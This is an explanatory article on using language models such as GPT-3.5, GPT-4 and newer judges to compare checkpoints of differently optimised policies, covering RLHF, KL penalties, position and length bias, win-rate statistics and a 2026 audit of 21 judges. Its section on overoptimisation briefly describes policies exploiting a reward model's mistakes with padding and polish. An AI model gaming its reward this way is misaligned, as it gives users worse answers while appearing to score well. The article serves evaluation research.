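# GPT-3.5 and later models as pairwise judges of differently optimised policies

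## How a language model compares two policies

A pairwise judge is a language model that reads two pieces of text and picks the better one. Since 2023, researchers have used such judges, at first mostly OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to compare versions of other language models, because human raters are slow and expensive. Sometimes the judge prefers the version that had less training, and it is often hard to tell whether the training or the judge is at fault.

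Suppose a team is training a model to summarise forum posts and keeps two checkpoints (saved copies), one from early in the run and one from near its end. Both summarise a post in which someone asks whether to lend money to a brother. The early checkpoint writes two sentences, while the late one writes four and adds that the poster feels torn. A researcher gives GPT-3.5 the post and the two summaries, labelled A and B, and asks which summary is better. The researcher repeats this for a few hundred posts. Each checkpoint's win rate is the share of comparisons it won.

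In reinforcement learning terms, each checkpoint is a policy, a rule for choosing outputs. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible reply y and draws one. A transcript is the recorded text of one run, which may be a single reply, a whole dialogue or a sequence of actions. The judge is given only one transcript from each policy.

### How training moves a policy

After general pre-training, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the next step in the standard recipe. People rank pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict the rankings by scoring each output, and a learning algorithm then changes the policy to raise that score. The usual algorithm, proximal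 policy optimisation (PPO), samples outputs from the current policy, collects their scores, and raises the probability of choices that turned out better than expected, but it removes the incentive to push any probability beyond a set ratio of its old value.

The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, so developers also penalise the policy for straying from its starting point. The quantity that training tries to raise is

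expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy, normally the SFT model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over all replies y of π(y|x) × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The divergence measures how much more probable the trained policy's replies have become, on a log scale, averaged over the replies it gives. If the trained policy typically gives its own replies twenty times the probability that the SFT model gave them, the divergence is about log 20, or 3. The penalty subtracted from the reward is the divergence multiplied by a coefficient β. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, used a default β of 0.05, so a divergence of 3 lowers the reward by 0.15 points. They say the penalty is meant to keep completions plausible under the SFT model and to prevent mode collapse, in which a policy gives nearly the same output again and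 again.

Two other common methods are direct preference optimisation (DPO) and best-of-n sampling. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as another way to reach the same penalised optimum. Best-of-n does not change the model's weights. For each prompt, it draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Its divergence from the starting policy is close to log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64.

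One policy can be less optimised than another because it had fewer training steps, a larger β, a smaller n, or a more conservative update rule, such as PPO with a tighter limit on each update. But a long run under a heavy penalty can finish closer to the SFT model than a short run under a light one, which is a good reason to report the distance itself. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) does this, measuring the degree of optimisation as KL from the initial policy.

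Optimising a policy further against a reward model can make the policy worse. The reward model learns from a finite set of human comparisons and picks up accidental patterns in them. If raters tended to like longer summaries, it will reward length. Early in training, the easiest ways to raise the score are mostly real improvements, such as covering the main point of the post. Later increases in the score come increasingly from padding and other ways of exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The score keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls. Researchers have fitted a formula to quality as a function of KL. Training past the point where quality starts to fall is called overoptimisation, and a judge that prefers an earlier checkpoint to an overoptimised one is correct.

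Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, proved that improving the DPO objective does not guarantee a higher win rate. A later DPO checkpoint can therefore lose to an earlier one even if the training loss fell throughout, so they advise choosing among checkpoints by win rate.

### The judging procedure

A well-known prompt for comparing two answers comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must write a short explanation and then finish with a letter in double square brackets: A, B, or C for a tie. The prompt also tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, but GPT-3.5 still often picked whichever answer came first.

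The result of a comparison depends on the criterion as much as on the judge. For summaries, Brown and colleagues asked which one better covered the most important points of a forum post without unimportant detail. For dialogue, they asked which reply was more helpful and harmless, and listed honesty, helpfulness, safety and clarity as criteria. A policy that training has made more thorough and less cautious gains on one of these criteria and loses on another, but the judge's single-letter answer doesn't show this trade-off.

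Researchers could instead have the judge score each answer alone, say from 1 to 10, and compare the scores. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) call this pointwise evaluation in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, and note that it can disagree with pairwise judging. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when comparing them directly. Pairwise judging works best where differences are subtle, as they usually are between two checkpoints of one model.

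To control for answer order, researchers run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same answer won both times, and treated split verdicts as ties. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) averaged the probability that the judge gave to each label over the two orders. Under either rule, a judge that always chose the first answer would produce a win rate of exactly 50%. Pure position bias would therefore show up as no preference between the policies, which is much less harmful than a false preference.

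Ties then need a convention, and the choice can move the headline number a long way. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* has a small example, in which four language models and a group of non-expert annotators compared a policy after reinforcement learning with the base policy it started from. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that the majority verdict of the models was 63.3% wins for the trained policy, 23.3% ties and 13.3% losses. The human majority gave it 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses, with most of the rest presumably ties. Three common ways of counting turn these verdicts into rather different win rates:

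| Counting rule | Model judges | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 63% | 51% |
| A tie counts as half a win | 75% | 71% |
| Ties left out | 83% | 85% |

Under the first counting rule, the models appear to favour the trained policy much more than people do, but under the last, people appear to favour it slightly more. Public leaderboards usually give half credit for ties, but a win rate is hard to interpret without its counting rule.

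A program must also extract the verdict from the judge's text, and this step fails surprisingly often. In a pilot study reported in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) lost about 24% of the verdicts of one judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the model fell into repetitive text and hit the length limit before reaching a verdict. The pilot's very small reasoning budget was partly responsible. Forcing the output into a fixed structure, with separate fields for the explanation and the verdict, reduced the failures to nearly zero. Lost verdicts shrink the sample, and they also affect the two policies unevenly if long or strange answers are more likely to make the judge fail, although Ayyagari found no sign that the losses clustered on particular prompts.

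Public benchmarks mostly compare every model with one fixed reference model, rather than comparing two policies directly as above. AlpacaEval 2, for example, has 805 prompts and uses a version of GPT-4 as the reference. Benchmarks do this to reduce the number of comparisons. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) needed 173,250 comparisons per judge to cover all pairs of 22 models on 750 prompts, against 16,500 with a single reference. But using a reference discards information, because when both checkpoints lose to it on a prompt, the result doesn't show which of them is better. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the study, beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts and made the worst reference of the 22. Mid-ranked models made the best references. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using a reference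 to compare three or fewer models, which includes comparing two checkpoints.

### From win rates to scores

Win rates against different opponents are hard to set side by side, so researchers often convert them into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy a number s and assumes that the chance of one policy beating another depends only on the gap between their numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

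Solving this for the gap gives s(A) − s(B) = log(w / (1 − w)), where w is A's win rate over B. A win rate of 60% is a gap of 0.41, and 70% is a gap of 0.85. Gaps add up, so in an example from Zhang and Ranganath where A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, the gap between A and C is 1.25 and A must beat C with probability 0.778. With many policies, no set of scores will reproduce every observed win rate, so a program looks for the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. Elo ratings are the same scores on a wider scale, where a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one and a 60% win rate corresponds to a 70-point gap.

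The conversion shows that a strong reference model can make the difference between two policies look small. Suppose the early checkpoint beats the reference on 20% of prompts and the late one on 14%, a gap of six points. The corresponding odds are 0.25 and 0.16, from which Bradley–Terry predicts that the early checkpoint would win 61% of direct comparisons with the late one.

That prediction depends on the judge being consistent, but judges are not entirely consistent. Xu and colleagues looked for verdicts that break transitivity, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they found violations on 4% of instructions when the three models differed widely in strength and on 8% when all three were close. The outright cycles disappeared when results were averaged over all instructions, but the ranking of the models still changed with the choice of reference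 model. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results brought the ranking closer to that of human voters. With only two policies, there is a single win rate, and the Bradley–Terry score expresses it on a different scale.

### Sampling error

A win rate from a finite set of prompts is an estimate. If the true win rate is p and the n comparisons are independent, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, as Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/805), about 1.8 points, and the margin about 3.5 points. A result of 53% is compatible with an even match. (Ties worth half a win reduce the spread somewhat, so the formula is then a little too cautious.)

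Comparing two checkpoints through a reference model tends to increase the standard error. If each checkpoint wins about half its comparisons with the reference, each win rate has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 2.5 points if the analyst treats the results as separate samples. Miller recommends taking the difference prompt by prompt, which reduces the error to 1.8 points when the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5.

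Many research papers use far fewer than 805 prompts. Brown and colleagues proposed an alternative to PPO called KLQ and trained billion-parameter models with each method. The two methods were about equal on reward-model score and KL, so neither policy was clearly less optimised. They then had GPT-4o mini compare the outputs on 32 prompts per dataset, in both orders, which gave 64 verdicts for each setting of the KL penalty. KLQ had the higher win rate at every setting, on both summaries and dialogue.

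A win rate from 64 verdicts normally has a 95% margin of error between 12 and 17 points. If the verdicts were independent, the standard error would be 6.25 points and the margin about 12. But each prompt supplies two verdicts on the same pair of texts, and a correlation of r between them multiplies the variance by 1 + r. At r = 1, the second verdict adds no information, so the effective sample size is 32 and the margin is about 17 points. Strong position bias can make r negative and the margin smaller, but only because the two verdicts then cancel. The published error bars look tighter because they are 80% intervals, which extend only about 8 points to each side for 64 independent verdicts.

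A KLQ win rate of 60% at one setting would therefore be weak evidence. Agreement across settings is stronger evidence, because each setting used newly trained policies. But every setting used the same 32 prompts and the same judge, so a quirk in how GPT-4o mini judges responses to those prompts would affect the results each time. Brown and colleagues call their experiments preliminary in scale.

Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% requires a margin of error of at most 5 points, which takes at least 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or roughly 385, independent comparisons. With that many, a policy whose true win rate is 55% will exceed the threshold for significance only about half the time. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 785 comparisons, or 617 with a one-sided test, the figure that Don-Yehiya and colleagues give. Their test ignores ties, so if 39% of comparisons are ties, it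 takes 1,012 comparisons to get 617 that count.

Rerunning the same comparisons is a poor substitute for adding more prompts. Judges sometimes change their verdicts on identical input, even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness. When ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on AlpacaEval 2 were compared two at a time, the verdicts differed in 5.3% of cases. Yet Ayyagari found that no model switched between winning and losing overall against the reference, and traced most of the uncertainty in the ranking to the choice of prompts. The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add further uncertainty, which ordinary error bars leave out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore treats an interval from reruns alone as a lower bound, and projects that averaging over several judges would help more than any other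 single change.

### When the less-optimised policy wins

If the early checkpoint of the summarising model beats the late one, there are four possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

The late checkpoint's summaries may really be worse. If overoptimisation has made them padded or repetitive, careful human readers comparing the same pairs would agree with the judge.

Or the judge may be biased. Random mistakes alone cannot produce the result, since a judge that is right 75% of the time, whichever summary is better, lowers a true 60% win rate to 55% but never below 50%. Mistakes that favour one checkpoint can produce it. Suppose the late checkpoint is truly better on 60% of posts, and the judge picks it on only 60% of those, but picks the early one on 90% of the posts where the early one is better. The late checkpoint then wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40%, and more posts would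 only make the wrong answer look more certain. Repeated trials don't help either, because averaging doesn't remove a systematic preference, as *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out for judges that favour the first position. A set of comparisons with human labels does help. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses one to estimate the judge's two error rates and correct the raw score. In this example the correction is (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), which recovers the true 60%.

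The judge may also lack information that would have changed its verdict. A late checkpoint may give the right figure where an early one gave a plausible wrong one, but a judge that cannot look the figure up will judge by the prose. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. That fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand.

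Finally, the result may be due to chance. If an early checkpoint wins 56 of 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 points, so chance alone could explain the win. This is the easiest of the four explanations to test, because a few hundred fresh prompts will usually show whether chance was the cause, though they won't correct a biased or badly informed judge.

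## How reliable GPT-3.5 was as a judge, and how current judges compare

GPT-3.5 was a cheap but poor judge. Its verdict often depended on which answer came first, and padded or polished answers easily misled it. The best current judges have far less position bias, though some widely used ones still show a lot of it. Evidence conflicts on whether current judges favour longer answers.

### The MT-Bench tests of 2023

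Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions ranging from creative writing to mathematics, to compare chatbots. To measure position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer the first turn of each question twice, with enough randomness that the two answers differed. Each judge then compared each pair in both orders. The two answers were usually similar in quality because the same model wrote both.

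| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured first slot | Favoured second slot | Unreadable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

This is a hard test, but it is similar to comparing two checkpoints of one model. Position bias shrinks when the answers differ more in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 67.5% of questions when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, a model of similar strength, and on 98.8% when it compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training.

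The wording of the prompt also changed GPT-3.5's results. Its consistency fell to 38.8% with a shorter prompt that left out the warning about position and the request for an explanation. Asking for two scores instead of a winner raised it to 55%, as did adding three worked examples of good judgments. With the examples, however, GPT-3.5 favoured the second slot more often than the first (28.7% against 16.2%).

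To test for verbosity bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased copy before the original, so that a five-item list became a ten-item list with every point made twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in 2 (8.7%). One padded answer gave two definitions each for transcription and translation, the two steps by which cells turn genes into proteins. GPT-3.5 described it as more detailed and more comprehensive than the original.

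GPT-4 did much worse at mathematics, failing in 14 of 20 gradings, and it could fail even on problems it could solve. When asked for the total price of ten books, it got the right answer, $280, by itself, but as a judge it endorsed an answer of $295 and made an arithmetic slip that led to the same figure. Telling GPT-4 to solve each problem before grading still left 6 failures in 20, because it often repeated mistakes from the answers it was reading. GPT-3.5 had a similar weakness, though Zheng and colleagues give no failure rate for it.

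GPT-3.5 looks better in their comparison with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. Counting ties, and treating any verdict that changed with the order of the replies as a tie, GPT-3.5 agreed with the visitor on 54% of about 3,000 votes, against 64% for GPT-4. When both the visitor and the judge picked a winner, GPT-3.5 agreed 83% of the time and GPT-4 87%. The judges differed more in the number of such cases, which was 1,567 for GPT-3.5 and 1,944 for GPT-4. So GPT-3.5's verdicts were fairly good when they stayed the same after the replies were swapped, at least on pairs of different chatbots, which are easier to tell apart than two checkpoints.

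### Two harder tests

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found even stronger position bias. They compared Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, with ChatGPT and with Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model, on 80 questions. The GPT-3.5 judge was OpenAI's March 2023 version. They instructed it not to let the order of the answers affect its judgment.

| Judge | Opponent | Vicuna's win rate when shown first | Vicuna's win rate when shown second | Verdicts that changed with the order |
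|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |

A researcher using GPT-3.5 as the judge could have made Vicuna beat ChatGPT on either 66 or 2 of the 80 questions by choosing which model's answer came first.

Here GPT-3.5 favoured the second slot, whereas on MT-Bench it usually favoured the first. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it had the judge score both answers before explaining the scores, so the explanation could not inform them. When Wang and colleagues asked for a direct choice between the answers instead, the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 82.5% to 50%. But on MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 still favoured the first slot when asked for scores. Since the direction of the bias can change with the prompt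 and the material, nobody can correct an old GPT-3.5 result by assuming that the first answer had the advantage.

Besides position bias, a judge may fail to tell an answer that does what the user asked from one that merely looks good. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs of answers, and only one answer in each pair follows the instruction. The 100 "natural" pairs come from existing preference data. In the 319 "adversarial" pairs, the wrong answer tends to have the better tone or format. The largest adversarial group pairs a weak model's answer to the right instruction with a strong source's answer to a similar but different one. For example, if the instruction is to decline an invitation, a clumsy letter declining it might be paired with an elegant letter accepting it.

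Two experts who had not built the benchmark agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs. Given a prompt with explicit rules, such as prioritising following the instruction over style, GPT-4 chose correctly on 95.5% of natural pairs and 80.8% of adversarial ones. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was correct on 81.5% and 30.6%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

The adversarial score understates GPT-3.5's reliability, because Zeng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to select the pairs. They had four GPT-3.5 judges compare each candidate pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. But Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model that was not used in the selection, also scored only 37.1%, so many judges of that generation were probably swayed by polish.

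Two reward models from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human-feedback training, made the same mistake as GPT-3.5, scoring 31.1% and 38.0% on the adversarial pairs. A policy trained against either could earn reward for responses that are more polished but worse at the task. GPT-3.5 would tend to prefer those responses too, so it is a poor check on this kind of overoptimisation.

Biases toward long and polished answers would help a late checkpoint more often than an early one, because training against a reward model tends to add length and polish. If GPT-3.5 preferred the less-optimised policy even though the other policy wrote longer and more polished answers, neither bias can explain the verdict. They could explain it if training made the answers shorter or plainer.

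Zeng and colleagues also had judges compare answers to two-digit additions, one right and one wrong. With the rules prompt, the June version of GPT-3.5 changed its verdict on every pair when the order of the answers was swapped, so its accuracy was 50%. It apparently could not tell which sum was right and chose by position instead. GPT-4 was right 63.9% of the time, and 94.4% when it first wrote its own answer and its own list of criteria. This suggests that a judge can show position bias because it lacks the information it needs to compare the answers.

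### What position bias does to a win rate

Suppose that in a share b of its verdicts, a judge picks the first slot regardless of content, and that it otherwise picks the better output. If a policy is truly better on a share p of prompts, its win rate will be

- b + (1 − b)p when it always appears first,
- (1 − b)p when it always appears second,
- ½ + (1 − b)(p − ½) when it appears equally often in each slot.

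On the near-identical MT-Bench answers, b was about one half for GPT-3.5. With b = 0.5, a policy with a true win rate of 60% has a measured win rate of 80% if its answer always comes first and 30% if it always comes second. With balanced orders, the measured rate is 55%, which is still above 50%, but by 5 points instead of 10.

A fixed order can therefore create a false win for the less-optimised policy. If a script always puts the early checkpoint first, a late checkpoint that is better on 60% of prompts will appear to lose 70% of the comparisons. The first thing to check in any old GPT-3.5 result is how the researchers handled order.

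The difference between the first two win rates is b, so the bias can be calculated by running both orders. When GPT-3.5 compared Vicuna with Alpaca, it favoured the second slot. Vicuna won 90% in that slot and 37.5% in the other, so b = 0.525. The remaining 47.5% of verdicts depended on content, and Vicuna won 0.375 / 0.475 of those, or 79%. A plain average of the two orders gives 64%. GPT-4 put Vicuna's win rate at 92.5%, so the correction moves GPT-3.5's estimate in the right direction, but it is rough with 80 questions and ignores ties.

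Position bias reduces statistical power even when the orders are balanced. The number of comparisons needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting half the gap takes about four times as many. An unbiased judge needs roughly 195 comparisons to detect a true 60% win rate four times out of five, while a judge with b = 0.5 needs about 785. Those comparisons are better used to judge every prompt in both orders, because the slot-driven verdicts then cancel within each prompt and add no noise. About 390 prompts, each judged twice, are enough.

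This calculation assumes that answer order decides the verdict equally often whichever policy is better. In practice, order mostly decides pairs of similar quality, so balancing the orders may not even preserve which policy wins. Suppose training improved a model's answers slightly on 60% of prompts and damaged them badly on the other 40%. If order decided all the close pairs and each pair was judged in both orders, the late checkpoint would win half of the 60% and none of the 40%, for a win rate of 30%. The early checkpoint would win because of real damage, even though the late checkpoint gave the better answer more often. Reporting how many verdicts stayed the same after the answers were swapped, alongside the win rate, would alert readers to this possibility.

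### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually validate a judge by how often it agrees with people. Raw agreement can flatter a judge, because two raters who answered at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each verdict. If both raters choose A in half of all pairs and B in the other half, they will agree on 50% of pairs by chance, and an observed agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

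In Wang and colleagues' comparison of Vicuna with ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 matched the majority verdict of three human annotators on 44.4% of questions. Chance would have produced about 41%, so its kappa was 0.06, compared with 0.24 for GPT-4. The annotators averaged 0.54, though this is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority.

Wang and colleagues improved both judges by having them explain before scoring, sampling three explanations for each order of the two responses, and averaging the scores. This raised GPT-3.5's kappa to 0.31, higher than GPT-4's with the original prompt, and raised GPT-4's to 0.37. A 2023 comparison that used GPT-3.5 carefully may therefore deserve more trust than one that used GPT-4 carelessly.

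### The 2026 audit of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) is the largest recent test of judges. It covers about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models, the newest released in March 2026. GPT-3.5 was not among them. The verdicts come from three benchmarks: 2,391 MT-Bench pairs with expert human preferences, 350 JudgeBench pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of chosen and rejected answers.

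In the audit, position bias was the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the first answer shown, with every pair shown in both orders. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Price and reputation did not reliably predict bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a bias of 0.125, and GPT-5.4, one of the newest models tested, had 0.083.

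The share of verdicts that change when the order changes is easier to interpret, and it can replace b in the formulas above if all the changes favour one slot. For Qwen 3 8B it was 18.9% on MT-Bench, which does not fit well with a position bias of 0.192. Without ties, changes in 18.9% of verdicts can move the first slot's share by at most 0.095, so ties or a different calculation must have affected the 0.192 figure. Across the 17 judges tested this way, the average was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, where the right answer is harder to identify.

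GPT-4o mini, the judge in Brown and colleagues' comparison of KLQ with PPO, changed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench when the order of the two responses was swapped. If all the changes on JudgeBench favoured the same position, a researcher would need about 2.6 times as many comparisons as with an unbiased judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 3.5% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 2.0% on JudgeBench, which is negligible for most purposes.

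Repeating the same comparison does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias in the audit but also the highest test–retest reliability, 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-highest reliability, 0.988. A judge that always chose the first slot would be perfectly repeatable, though Norman and colleagues call the combination of high reliability and strong position bias a paradox.

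On MT-Bench, the judges in the audit agreed with the human experts on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The difference between raw agreement and kappa was 34 to 41 points for every judge. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can explain only part of this difference. If A, B and tie were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, but its actual kappa was 0.511.

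Most of the rest probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the human experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.511 with chance agreement of one third implies that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on about 67% of all pairs. So roughly half of the 34 points comes from including ties, and the other half from correcting for chance. Both adjustments belong in a fair assessment of a judge that will compare checkpoints, since close pairs are common in those comparisons.

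That 67% is barely higher than the 66% agreement with human experts, ties included, that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 on MT-Bench in 2023. The experts agreed with one another only 63% of the time. The benchmark's labels are too noisy to show much progress, and all 21 judges have similar scores on it.

Judges have clearly improved on questions with a right answer. On JudgeBench, kappa rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875. On MT-Bench, the three GPT models scored almost the same, at 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge that matches people's preferences may be nearly useless for telling whether training made a policy more accurate. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison even, and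 some judges might do better with it on.

### Length and formatting

Norman and colleagues also report that verbosity bias has almost vanished. Across MT-Bench pairs, they correlated each judge's verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that verdicts follow length exactly.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026), a study of ways to reduce judges' biases, reached a different conclusion by deliberately changing the length of answers. A model expanded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts, so an unbiased judge should call the two versions a tie. Soumik scored each judge by the share of 50 pairs on which it preferred the longer version, minus the share on which it preferred the shorter. All five of Soumik's judges were also in the audit, so the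 choice of models cannot explain the disagreement.

| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the longer version (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error on Soumik's scores is up to 0.28. The preference for length is clear for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro and likely for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the other two scores are compatible with no preference.

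Soumik's test is better evidence than the near-zero correlations with length. In natural pairs, longer answers tend to be better, so even an unbiased judge should show some correlation. The MT-Bench answers include some from Alpaca-13B, which was trained on examples averaging 65 tokens (word fragments), and some from Vicuna-13B, whose examples averaged 373. Vicuna is much the better model, so any competent judge will often pick its longer answers. A correlation of almost exactly zero is therefore suspicious. It is also smaller than chance would usually produce. With 2,391 pairs, unrelated quantities typically show a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, yet all 21 values are below 0.011. A calculation error could be responsible, such as pooling both answer orders without reversing the sign of the length difference for the swapped order, which would cancel out any real preference.

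The judges in Soumik's study did not simply reward length. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, every judge correctly preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. But some prompts meant to improve judging made some models favour padding more. When GPT-4o had to reason step by step before its verdict, its score for this bias rose from −0.04 to +0.26. Researchers who correct win rates for length should therefore measure the bias with the prompt they use for judging.

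Formatting had a larger effect than length. Soumik showed judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type). On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators, one of them Soumik, chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Two annotators is a small sample, but a checkpoint that has only learned to use more bullet points could gain a lot from this bias.

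Soumik's data show that answer order still affects verdicts on real pairs. When Soumik judged 400 MT-Bench pairs in both orders and counted split verdicts as ties, GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%, and Llama's from 4% to 17%. Soumik nevertheless calls position bias negligible, at 0.04 or less, based on a test that showed judges two identical answers. Such a test can miss the bias, because Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that judges always called identical answers a tie, even though GPT-3.5's verdict changed with the order on about half of the nearly identical pairs.

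The most effective remedy combined a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging in both orders. It raised agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no clear difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, the same five judges scored between 66.5% and 83.5% with a minimal prompt. GPT-3.5's score on the whole benchmark works out at about 40%, though the way the pairs were selected put it at a disadvantage.

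Judging in both orders reduced accuracy on LLMBar, from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o. This is mostly because LLMBar has no ties, so Soumik counted every split verdict as an error. A win rate that gives half credit for ties does not have this penalty.

### Checking a judge and rerunning old comparisons

Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum set of checks before anyone relies on a judge. Researchers should report kappa or a similar statistic as the main measure of agreement, and measure position bias by running every pair in both orders. They should repeat the judging at least three times at temperature zero, with caching off so that the system cannot return a stored verdict. They should use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers. If test–retest reliability exceeds 0.95, they should confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge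 reliable.

These checks would have exposed GPT-3.5's position bias immediately but missed its bias towards repeated lists, because none of them covers length or formatting. Norman and colleagues advise against giving verbosity bias much attention under standard prompts, but Soumik's results make that advice look premature. If two checkpoints differ in length or style, it is sensible to also pad or reformat some of the early checkpoint's answers and see whether the judge's verdict changes. A benchmark score averages over many kinds of text, so it cannot replace a sample of human verdicts on the checkpoints' own outputs.

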